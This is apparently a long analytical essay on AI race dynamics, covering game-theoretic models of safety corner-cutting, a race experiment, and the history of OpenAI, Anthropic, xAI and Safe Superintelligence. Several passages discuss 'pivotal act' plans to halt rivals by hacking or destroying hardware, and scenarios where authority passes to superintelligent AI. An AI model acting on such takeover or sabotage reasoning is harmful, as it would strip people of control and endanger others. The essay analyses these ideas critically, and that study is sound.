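A team that knows nothing about its position gains little from cutting a precaution, and it runs the extra risk even when it would have won anyway. A leader that knows its rival is close behind has to cut a great deal to stay ahead. Frightened developers may spy on one another to learn how far their rivals have got, and so make the race more dangerous. But when enmity is 0.5 or less, two teams that know both capabilities run less risk than two that each know only their own.

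As in Gan's model, more teams make the race more dangerous, at least when every team knows the others' capabilities as well as its own. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 run a 67% risk, the same as two teams with an enmity of 1, so three extra teams cancel the benefit of halving enmity.

These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured a real AI company's lead or enmity on these scales. The model also assumes that every precaution slows development, whereas some safety work makes AI more useful to customers. Armstrong and colleagues also vary how much capability counts compared with caution, which changes the risk. If the teams' capabilities ranged from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 that knew each other's capabilities would face a 23% risk, because the leading team would usually be too far ahead for its rival to catch up by skipping precautions.

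### Plans to shut everyone else down

A developer has more reason to fear a rival that actually plans to stop everyone else. Some people who worry about AI think the first team to build a safe AGI should do this by force, which they call a pivotal act. The AI researcher Andrew Critch had met at least a dozen people who were serious about the idea, and in 2022 he argued that the plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out.

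A team willing to hack into rival laboratories' computers or destroy their hardware has to hire people who will accept a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world. Other institutions stop wanting to work with it, and as it grows, its own members may stop trusting one another. Some members leave and reveal the plan. Rival laboratories then begin to fear for their physical safety in case the operation goes wrong, so they become more desperate to finish first and take more risks. If the team builds AGI, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before its competitors can shut it down or defend themselves.

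Critch agreed with the plan's supporters that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world let other projects continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denied that the first team therefore has to use force. He expected that the team would probably have other surprising capabilities before it had AGI, and it could demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who could help bring in regulation. He even thought humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, as long as AGI companies were not the ones planning to do so.

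Several readers replied that Critch had listed the costs of the plan without comparing it with the alternatives. One pointed out that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists had demonstrated the danger and no great economic interest stood in the way. The reader doubted that a demonstration of dangerous AI would work better, and thought a single team was many times more likely to succeed than an agreement among governments, even allowing for the fear its plan would cause. Critch answered that the reader was still judging the act by itself and ignoring the years of preparation, which would frighten everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky was just as doubtful about governments, and suggested that Critch try to get gain-of-function research banned first.

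In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) proposed that many people and institutions could together change humanity's course through many smaller acts. One commenter said the remaining dispute was whether anyone could name a workable strategy that included nothing politically unthinkable. The reader who had raised gain-of-function research later partly conceded, because within about a year governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work.

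One reader doubted that plans for a pivotal act affect the race much, because developers already have more than enough reasons to race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the effect depends on how high enmity already is. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and news of a rival's plan adds 0.2 to the runner-up's enmity. If commerce has already raised enmity to 0.8, the news raises the chance of disaster from 75% to 80%. If enmity starts at only 0.25, the chance rises from 20% to 56%. The objection is therefore strong if the companies already regard defeat as ruin, but weak if they expect to do fairly well under a rival.

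Critch had no measurements of the fear he described, and in 2022 he was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to want a pivotal act. But at least one head of a leading laboratory, Altman, has since considered that a rival might attempt one. He included such a plan among his three endings for the race.

A plan to control all other AI can also remove one reason for caution. A pseudonymous EA Forum note, *Claim*, compares two versions of a game between equally capable developers. Both get 0 if nobody builds the AI and −1 in a catastrophe. In the first version, whoever builds a friendly AI immediately controls all other AI development, so the world runs the risk only once, however many developers race. In the second, both developers finish their projects, and each project could cause a catastrophe.

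Suppose the risk is 50%, and each developer values its own friendly AI at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.49, so they hardly care who wins. The first version gives these payoffs:

| | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 |
| Both race | −0.2525 each |
| One holds back while the other races | −0.255 for the one that holds back |

If a developer expects the other to race, it does very slightly better by racing too, although both would much prefer that neither raced. This holds at any level of risk and however little they care who wins. In the second version, however, joining the race lowers a developer's expected payoff from −0.255 to about −0.63, because it adds a second chance of catastrophe. With these preferences, mutual racing is stable only if the risk per project is below about 0.3%. The note's results were not carefully checked, but they follow from the payoffs.

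Developers who believe the winner will stop everyone else have less reason to worry that their own project adds to the danger. They could expect this of a benevolent winner as easily as of a tyrant.

### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a similar conclusion about when developers release AGI. Two players each decide whether to deploy first. Deployment costs *I*, and the AGI is safe with probability *π*. If it is safe, it is worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. If it is not, both players lose *D*. The leader expects

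(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

and the follower expects

*SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same whether a player leads or follows. The player therefore prefers to lead whenever *V* is above *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*], however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose deployment costs $1 trillion, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything. The AGI would have to be worth at least the following amounts before anyone deployed it:

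| Who decides | If a catastrophe costs each player $20 trillion | If it costs each player $40 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| A player that fears its rival will deploy first | $1.25 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| A player with no rival, counting its own losses | $6.25 trillion | $11.25 trillion |
| A planner counting both players' losses | $11.25 trillion | $21.25 trillion |

Tan calls the gap between the first two rows the "suicide region". A player in this region expects to lose by deploying, but deploys anyway because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first. A worse catastrophe widens the region because it raises the value in the second row and leaves the first unchanged. Tan therefore doubts that a smaller disaster would serve as a warning and slow the race, because there would still be only one winner.

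A player who thinks its rival is careless has a further reason to hurry, which Tan calls the saviour premium. Suppose a player believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. If a catastrophe would cost $20 trillion, the 10-point difference makes deploying first worth an extra $2 trillion to that player. This is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if its AGI were otherwise worth nothing. Both players can believe they are the safer one, and the more they fear a catastrophe, the harder this belief makes them race.

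The saviour premium comes from distrust of a rival's engineering, so it would remain even if the rival promised never to rule anyone. Fear of the rival's rule would add to it. Tan writes that the loser would give up its sovereignty, but the winner-takes-all equations set the payoff for losing a safe race at zero. If living under the winner's rule cost the loser $1 trillion, the basic threshold in the example would fall from $1.25 trillion to $0.25 trillion.

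The catastrophe cancels out only because each player assumes that if it waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous AGI. If the rival might wait too, the player's own restraint could prevent the catastrophe. With a 90% chance that the rival goes ahead, the threshold is $1.75 trillion for a $20 trillion catastrophe and $2.25 trillion for a $40 trillion one. With a 50% chance, it is $3.75 trillion and $6.25 trillion. The size of the catastrophe therefore affects the threshold again, and more so the less certain the player is that its rival will go ahead.

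Tan defends the assumption by saying the model covers a race already under way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whom Tan cites, studied the earlier decision whether to race at all, and found that mutual restraint can last if the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change their speed at any moment, and they can also keep to a safe pace if the danger is great enough. Tan's result therefore applies best to the last weeks of a race between players who no longer try to influence each other.

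Accurate information about a rival's progress could help or hurt at that stage. A player that knows its rival is years from finishing can wait, but one that learns its rival is about to finish may release an unsafe AGI in a panic. Guaranteeing the loser a share of the AGI's value would help more reliably. In the example with a $20 trillion catastrophe, promising the loser 44% would raise the threshold to the planner's $11.25 trillion. But the loser would have to believe that a winner with superintelligence would keep the promise, and someone who fears the winner's rule is unlikely to believe that.

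### An experiment without would-be rulers

An online experiment suggests that people take risks in a race even when winning gives them no power over others. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing for "technological supremacy", but the prize was a bonus of 100 points, worth £2.

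In every round, both players chose to develop safely or unsafely. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 points more, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end got the bonus, and players who tied shared it. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the proportion of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

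If both players always chose safely, each could expect 59 points over an average race of nine rounds. The table compares this with what they could expect if they always chose unsafely, and with what people did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk of a setback | People | Expected points if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 27 | 56% |
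| 90% | 136 | 7 | 56% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found practically no difference (Cohen's *d* = −0.03, where 0.2 counts as small). People in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, were somewhat less careful than the other two groups (*d* = 0.34 and 0.32).

The researchers had also asked each person to choose among six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. People who chose the riskier gambles were no more likely to develop unsafely, so a taste for risk, at least as this test measures it, does not explain the unsafe choices.

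The other player's last move predicted players' choices better. After a rival's unsafe choice, the odds that a player would also choose unsafely were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis, which would raise an even chance to about 65% to 70%. But the researchers had not planned these analyses. In the one they had planned, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

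The evidence for the paper's title is weaker still. In one version of the analysis, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, provided both players had chosen safely in the round before (*p* = 0.048). The effect was smaller and not significant in a similar version that left out players' first moves. In simpler versions, players who were ahead chose unsafely slightly more often, but this difference was not significant either.

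Even if the effect of falling behind were solid, fear might not be the cause. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could earn 1.4 more points a round by choosing unsafely, without any risk. A laboratory that falls behind has no such protection if its AI causes a disaster.

In the experiment, people playing for a few pounds, with no prospect of ruling anyone, chose the unsafe option more than half the time, even when it could cost them nearly everything they had earned. This weakens the common inference that if an AI company cuts safety to keep up, its leaders must want to dominate or be unusually fond of risk.

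Fernández Domingos and Han kept the bonus the same for everyone and gave no player reason to fear the winner, so their results don't rule out that ambition and fear add to racing. To test what fear of a rival's rule adds, they could let the winner take the loser's earnings in some pairs and destroy them in others. The loser would have the same amount to fear in both groups, but the winner would have more to gain only in the first.

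## How the fight over control founded and funded laboratories

People who fear that one laboratory will control AGI can respond by founding another. OpenAI began this way in 2015, and people who left it later started Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Each new laboratory makes it less likely that one company will control AGI, but in Gan's model it also gives the others more reason to hurry. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that a single successful AGI project could resemble the ring in Tolkien's novels that gives its owner power over the world, but that many separate projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

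### Someone other than Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, in which case "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google already owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes his message among emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

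A month later Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals. He suggested that five people govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. They would use the technology for the good of the world and decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Musk agreed to all of it. He and Altman wanted to keep Google from having too much power, but if their plan had worked, five unelected people would have controlled the first AGI.

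The founders dropped the five-person board and soon qualified another safeguard, publishing their research. In January 2016, three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He argued that someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware could otherwise use their work to build an unsafe version. He thought everyone should still benefit from the finished AI, and Musk agreed. Under this plan, the rest of the world would have to trust OpenAI to share the benefits.

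Fear of falling behind Google affected OpenAI's budget from the start. Musk wanted to announce a commitment of $1 billion because he thought anything near $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to pay whatever other donors did not. On the day of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's researchers "massive counteroffers". The next day, OpenAI raised their salaries from $175,000 to $275,000.

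In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, asked Musk how much to offer new recruits. Musk told him to do whatever it took, and in the same message wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This is about as direct as evidence gets that fear of a rival's rule was one reason for the higher spending. It is much weaker evidence about DeepMind's philosophy, since Musk was describing a competitor.

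Even after the raise, OpenAI paid far less than its rivals. Facebook's AI laboratory had offered one of the founders about $1.25 million a year, though not in writing. Taking OpenAI's standard salary instead meant giving up almost $1 million a year, before counting a small stake in Y Combinator. In drafts of the founding announcement, Musk and Altman acknowledged that the pay was low and said they hoped the best researchers would care more about the goal and the structure. Worry about concentrated power therefore helped to fund OpenAI through the lower salaries its researchers accepted, as well as through donations. The announcement is poor evidence of what the founders wanted for themselves, because Musk thought its whole purpose was to attract talent.

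### The quarrel over who would be in charge

By 2017 OpenAI's researchers had concluded that they needed far more computing power. Sutskever estimated in July that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories, had around 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train models. OpenAI had 600. He asked for 5,000, which he thought would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year.

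Sutskever also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to new chips from the start-up Cerebras. With enough money, he wrote, OpenAI would have a real chance of setting the conditions under which AGI is born. The founders, who two years earlier had wanted to keep Google from being first, were now considering how to get far ahead of everybody. A rival who learned of a plan to keep the best chips from everyone else would have had good reason to worry, even though Sutskever expressed no wish to rule.

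OpenAI's leaders and Musk agreed that they should create a for-profit company, but disagreed about who should run it. According to *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), written in response to his lawsuit, Musk wanted most of the shares and the post of chief executive. He told Brockman and Sutskever in a September 2017 email that he would "unequivocally have initial control". But he expected his control to shrink quickly, until he had a quarter of the influence on a board of 16, and he thought that if everyone else on the board was against them, "we should probably lose". OpenAI also says he said on a call that he did not care about the shares for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. This is an unusual reason to want money, but it does not amount to a plan to govern the Earth.

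On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had convinced them that absolute control was extremely important to him. They feared that he would keep that control once the company was close to succeeding. They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship, so they argued that it made no sense to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

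They were suspicious of Altman too. They did not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it was connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had influenced them, and that this was why they had not objected to Musk's terms earlier. People rarely invent discreditable facts about themselves in a private letter, so the letter is better evidence than most that the founders cared about both money and control.

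Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He soon proposed that OpenAI become part of his car company, Tesla, with an immediate budget of $1 billion. The staff did not want to work at Tesla, and he resigned from OpenAI's board in February 2018.

The founders had come together partly out of fear that one person would control AGI, but the same fear divided them because none of them could prove that he would give up control later. At first this fear slowed OpenAI down, because the laboratory lost its main donor and a billion-dollar budget in the split. It sped up the wider race only later, when some of those who had quarrelled founded their own laboratories.

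### From donations to Microsoft

Donations could have paid for the laboratory Sutskever described in July 2017. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports AI safety, gave OpenAI $30 million that year, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation and sat on OpenAI's board, was reportedly annoyed by the move towards profit and hinted at more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman suggested $100 million, more than five times what Sutskever wanted for the next year's hardware.

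The founders' estimate of how much money they needed grew much faster than that. In December 2018 Musk told them that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that the work "needs billions per year immediately or forget it". He had left OpenAI by then and was planning AI research at Tesla, so he may have been too gloomy about its prospects. But Brockman had already reported in January that people were willing to donate and much more willing to invest.

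Microsoft had been helping OpenAI since 2016, for its own reasons. It first offered $60 million worth of computing for $10 million over three years if OpenAI would promote its cloud services to other developers. Musk said the terms made him nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement. In March 2019 OpenAI created its limited-profit company, and Microsoft invested that year. Commercial finance then replaced donations. The founders' worries about control still influenced the terms, such as the limit on profits and the nonprofit's authority, but they no longer determined how much OpenAI could spend.

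Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, explained Microsoft's investment in OpenAI to a jury in 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in Oakland, California. He testified that most people at Microsoft had been very sceptical of OpenAI's claims, because this was before ChatGPT. Microsoft was also looking for a way to compete with Google in AI research, according to an Associated Press story published by WTOP. Sutskever explained the need for capital to the jury: "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer". In this testimony, the reasons for the large sums were Microsoft's ordinary rivalry with Google and the price of computers.

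Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity and enriching themselves. OpenAI replied that he had supported the for-profit plan and was suing to help xAI. The Los Angeles Times reported that after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and that he said he would appeal. Because the verdict rested on timing, no court has ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders abandoned their mission or whether Musk wanted to control AGI.

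One of the trial exhibits, an email quoted by Willison (2026), complicates OpenAI's founding argument. In October 2022 Altman told the board that he wanted to release a free language model about as capable as GPT-3 before another company did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". In November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Altman may have changed his mind. But a leading company usually likes competition less than a newcomer does, and the email is better explained by an ordinary wish to protect a market position than by a wish to rule. If the tactic had worked, fewer laboratories would have been left to race, and those that remained would have had more power.

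### The laboratories that followed

Seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic in 2021. *Anthropic Said Mythos Is "Too Dangerous to Release"*, a newsletter article by alimcforever that is very hostile to the company, reports two explanations Dario Amodei has given for their departure. In 2023 he said the group had believed that models would keep improving as developers gave them more computing power, and that computing power alone would not give them good values. On a podcast he said more simply that it is pointless to argue with someone else's vision. He did not say in either account that he was trying to stop Altman, or anyone else, from ruling the world. The founders evidently wanted to decide how to build powerful AI, but people who start companies usually want to decide what the company makes.

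Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who funds research on catastrophic risks, led Anthropic's first funding round, $124 million in May 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave money to AI safety, led a $580 million round in April 2022. Both men received shares and could profit from them. But they invested before ChatGPT had shown how large the market was, and their donations suggest they also cared about who built advanced AI.

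Musk started xAI in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out. He said the company would try to understand the true nature of the universe, and that he wanted a third option besides Google and the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft. The second reason closely resembles Altman's reason for starting OpenAI in 2015, except that OpenAI was now one of the companies Musk wanted to rival. By this time, a founder with this aim could raise money from investors instead of donors. Investors put $6 billion into xAI in May 2024, less than two years after Altman had tried to make new efforts harder to fund.

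Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues the following month. They said it would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. That September it raised $1 billion, mostly from venture capital firms, although it had nothing to sell. The firms may have invested because the company had a chance of becoming dominant, or because Sutskever's reputation would make it valuable to a technology company that wanted to buy it.

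If money had been the only motive, it seems unlikely that anyone would have founded a laboratory with OpenAI's plans in 2015. OpenAI had no product, and Microsoft's staff still doubted its claims several years later. Karan Girotra, a Cornell Tech professor who spoke to the Associated Press about the trial, thinks uncertainty made AI a risky investment in OpenAI's early years, whereas companies now invest in it as they would in a factory. Without OpenAI, Microsoft would probably have found another way to challenge Google, but later. The fear of Google's control therefore seems to have brought serious competition forward, perhaps by several years.

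Anthropic's case is harder to judge. By 2021 OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, and the start-up Cohere had been trying since 2019 to sell language models to businesses. A commercial company would probably have entered the market in Anthropic's place, but few of those that did enter have stayed at the frontier. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3, and they might have stayed at OpenAI and made it stronger if they had not objected to how it was run.

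By 2023 ChatGPT had made the commercial case so obvious that another company would very likely have taken xAI's place. Musk could raise money and build data centres unusually fast, so a replacement might have been a weaker competitor. Safe Superintelligence is the least likely of the four to have had a commercially motivated replacement, since few businesspeople would promise investors not to sell anything before superintelligence. But because it has no products, it takes no customers from its rivals and has little effect on their commercial race. It affects them mainly by competing for researchers and by giving them a reason to fear that it will reach superintelligence first.

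A founder adds less danger if another company might have entered the race instead. In Gan's baseline, going from two laboratories to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. If there was an 80% chance that a purely commercial company would have taken the third place anyway, the founder's decision adds 4.4 percentage points on average. If that chance was 50%, it adds 11. Polborn's model would give different figures because a third developer makes the race slightly safer in that model.

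These sums also count each founding separately, though most were connected. Musk and Sutskever were part of the 2017 quarrel, and Anthropic's founders had been senior people at OpenAI. Without OpenAI, which its founders meant as a counterweight to Google, they might all still have worked on AI, but it is hard to believe that they would have founded the same three companies.

### Google and Meta

Much AI development went on without a fear of someone else's AGI. Google and Meta, then called Facebook, both had large laboratories before OpenAI existed. Sutskever estimated that Facebook's had 15,000 to 20,000 GPUs in 2017, at least 25 times as many as OpenAI. He was guessing about competitors, but even if the true number was half his estimate, advertising companies were paying for most of the computing at the frontier.

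Mark Zuckerberg was spending this money although he did not seem to believe that AI could take over. In remarks that the *New York Times* put to Musk in 2016, Zuckerberg had called Musk's fears "hysterical" and said that machines would stay subservient unless people really messed something up, though he had a business reason to reassure the public. Brockman's list of salaries from the same year includes a Facebook engineer on $800,000. Facebook most likely paid that much because AI improved its products, and Zuckerberg would hardly have needed to fear or want a singleton to approve the salary.

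*How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), which condenses a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, reports that Hassabis instead expected scientists and world leaders to govern the laboratory that built advanced AI, and to show it to the public only after they had solved the big problems. This plan could look like one mind ruling the world to someone as suspicious as Musk, or like a cautious scientist's attempt to avoid a race to someone more sympathetic. Hassabis now has to compete with Altman and Amodei in what VandeHei calls a race he didn't want.

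If nobody had founded OpenAI, Google would probably still have built powerful language models, since its researchers had invented the design that such models depend on. It might have sold them later, because chatbots could damage its search business. An investor-backed start-up could have challenged Google, but Google might have bought it, as it had bought DeepMind. OpenAI, which its founders started out of fear of Google, was harder to buy because it was a nonprofit with no shares to sell and many of its researchers had already refused better pay.

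### What the leaders have said about control

Altman has since described the wish to control AGI as a cause of the industry's conflicts. On 10 April 2026, hours after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, he wrote on his personal blog about a "ring of power". He meant "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", as PC Gamer quotes him, rather than AGI itself. His solution was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring". He wanted OpenAI to have a voice, "but not to have all the power", according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*.

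Altman has known most of the people involved for a decade, so his opinion that the idea makes them behave badly deserves some weight. But he was also defending himself. A critical profile of him had just appeared, the trial against Musk was approaching, and in the same post he said he was proud of having resisted Musk's attempt to control OpenAI alone. The emails partly support that claim. Sutskever and Brockman credited Altman with standing his ground when they were ready to ignore the question of control, but in the same letter they asked what he wanted for himself.

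Altman's October 2026 briefing, which described a scenario where one developer destroys everyone else's chips, is no better evidence of a rival's plans. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* presents the three endings as proposals that people in the industry had discussed, which doesn't show that anyone intended to carry them out.

*AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026, Axios) reported that an old Anthropic product slide, which became public during litigation, described the company's "vision for a better world" as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". People familiar with discussions inside Anthropic told Mills that some employees agree humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. A spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued publicly for human control of AI, and that Anthropic trains its model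 Claude not to undermine human oversight.

We can't tell from a few words on a slide several years old whether the person who wrote them was serious, whether the company's leaders agreed, or who would control the god. Amodei's public statements are more specific and more cautious. He wants to turn decisions over to AI in some cases where lives are at stake, and in 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research teams and perhaps distributing resources. But he has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions than AI would. These remarks don't amount to a plan for Anthropic to rule.

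Amodei's critics in Mills's article include Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work. Both compete with Anthropic for customers and staff, and both gain if the public thinks Anthropic wants to hand the world over to machines. These interests are a reason to treat their criticism with caution, and the same is true of much of what Musk and OpenAI have said about each other in court. OpenAI chose which emails to publish in its reply to Musk and blacked out parts of them.

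The private emails are better evidence than public statements, because the people who wrote them did not expect a jury to read them, but they are not necessarily sincere. In 2015 Altman wanted Musk's money, and he probably knew that Musk worried about Google. VandeHei reports from Roose's book that Altman's gift is to work out what someone wants and offer it to them. If that is right, his message about Google may reflect Musk's fears more than his own. The message still shows that the fear could raise money, which is what matters for the number of laboratories.

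What AI leaders say about themselves tells us very little about their ambitions, far less than what they sacrifice does. Suppose one leader in five wants to rule the world, and that 95% of those who do and 99% of those who don't condemn one-person rule in public. Hearing a leader condemn it lowers the chance that he wants to rule from 20% to about 19%.

Outsiders' explanations of motive have similar problems. VandeHei thinks Amodei believes he is building the bomb and must finish "before the reckless do", though it is unclear whether the reckless are in China or at OpenAI. That would make his motive fear, not ambition. A remark attributed to Anthropic in September, that "you can't do safety from second place", fits this reading. A laboratory that believes this will try to stay ahead whether or not it wants to rule. But the public source for the remark is a critic's list of the company's faults,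 which thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces along with Amodei's own list of costly decisions in favour of safety.

### Letting AI decide

People who want AI to have authority do not necessarily want authority for themselves. Altman drew this distinction in September 2026 when he listed losing the future to AI separately from rule by one person or company, according to The Western Journal. A passenger in a self-driving car lets a machine make life-and-death decisions without making the car's manufacturer a dictator. The manufacturer would have such power only if it made all the cars and could secretly change where they went.

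The same test applies to a superintelligence with wide authority. If the company that built it can change its instructions, the company rules through it. If nobody can, the company has given up its power along with everyone else, though it chose the AI's goals at the start. The builder of an AI that nobody can change might be happy for a rival to finish first, provided the rival's AI had good goals, but someone who wants to give the orders personally could never accept that. Rivals cannot tell which of these the builder wants, and either would frighten them.

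Authority could also pass to AI without anyone wanting it to. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, Dean Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and decide where to invest. Ball heads OpenAI's strategic futures team but speaks only for himself in the essay. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong reason to stop managing, and their competitors have to follow. People would lose their primacy over the economy because each company was trying to make a profit. Ball told Axios that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect such an outcome, and that only some of them think it would be good.

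Musk seems to be among those who expect it without wishing for it. He has long said that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors". He has backed technology that connects brains to computers so that people can keep up, and he is also building the AI. This expectation gives him a reason to hurry if he thinks he can influence the result, but it is not an ambition to rule.

In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball also worries about human rulers. Governments have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and therefore some measure of consent. Ball argues that AI could let a state enforce its will with machines and pay for it from the output of data centres, so that it no longer needed most people's cooperation. The danger would then come from the people directing an obedient AI.

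Opposing rule by AI can even lead someone towards concentrating power in human hands. In his Harvard lecture, Ball considered restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry, according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. The student paper's critic objected that this would probably give a few companies a monopoly, presumably including OpenAI. Ball would presumably answer that agreements with the government could limit them. Even so, when an AI executive insists that people must stay in control, it matters which people he means.

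## What developers gave up in 2026, and what they kept

In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its best models, Anthropic delayed starting its next one, and both withheld models they could have sold. Such sacrifices are better evidence of motive than speeches, since people tend to give up what they care about least. But a developer that gives up sales may still be keeping its lead, which matters far more than sales to a would-be ruler.

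### What each motive would refuse

A developer that wants profit resists losing sales, and one that wants security resists falling behind a hostile state. One that wants to dominate resists sharing or losing the lead, even if somebody pays it to. The three would therefore respond differently to some offers:

| Offer | Profit | Security | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a strong model from customers but use it for research | Reluctant | Willing | Willing |
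| Slow down with everyone else, keeping the same rank | Willing | Willing, if hostile states stay behind | Willing if ahead |
| Let a domestic rival overtake | Unwilling | Willing, if it trusts the rival | Unwilling |
| Let a domestic rival overtake, for a generous payment | Willing | Willing, if it trusts the rival | Unwilling |

Only the response to the last offer would distinguish a wish to dominate from commercial and military motives, and there is no sign that anyone made a developer that offer in 2026.

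Political scientists have studied this kind of refusal among states. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that a state may turn down a deal that benefits it because its partner would benefit more. He wrote the state's satisfaction with a deal as

*V − k(W − V)*

where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* is how much it minds the gap. Suppose a deal brings the leader 3 and its rival 5. A leader with a *k* of 0 cares only about its absolute gain and accepts. A leader with a *k* of 2 also cares about its relative gain, scores the deal at −1 and refuses. An extra payment of 1 would raise its score to 2 and change its mind, but only if the payment comes in something it values. A leader that counts its gains in power won't sell its position for money.

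Grieco thought that states mostly want to stop others from getting ahead because they want security. Robert Powell showed in 1991 that a state may worry about relative gains even if it only wants to be better off itself. If war can be worth fighting, a partner that gains more today can use those gains to attack later. The gap stops mattering when the losses from war would be too great. By the same reasoning, an AI company that doesn't want to rule can let a rival gain more than it does only if it trusts the courts to protect it.

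Duncan Snidal found, also in 1991, that such worries usually fade as the number of parties grows, because two parties that make a deal both gain on everyone else. Two developers that agree to slow down, however, both lose ground to everyone else. If only Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down, they would keep pace with each other but lose ground to Google, xAI and the Chinese laboratories.

### Promises that depend on rivals

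Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were not good enough. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic lost only some of its reputation for caution by making this change. The change is consistent with every motive, since a company seeking profit would want to keep its customers, one seeking security would fear that someone more careless would take over, and one seeking dominance would want to stay first.

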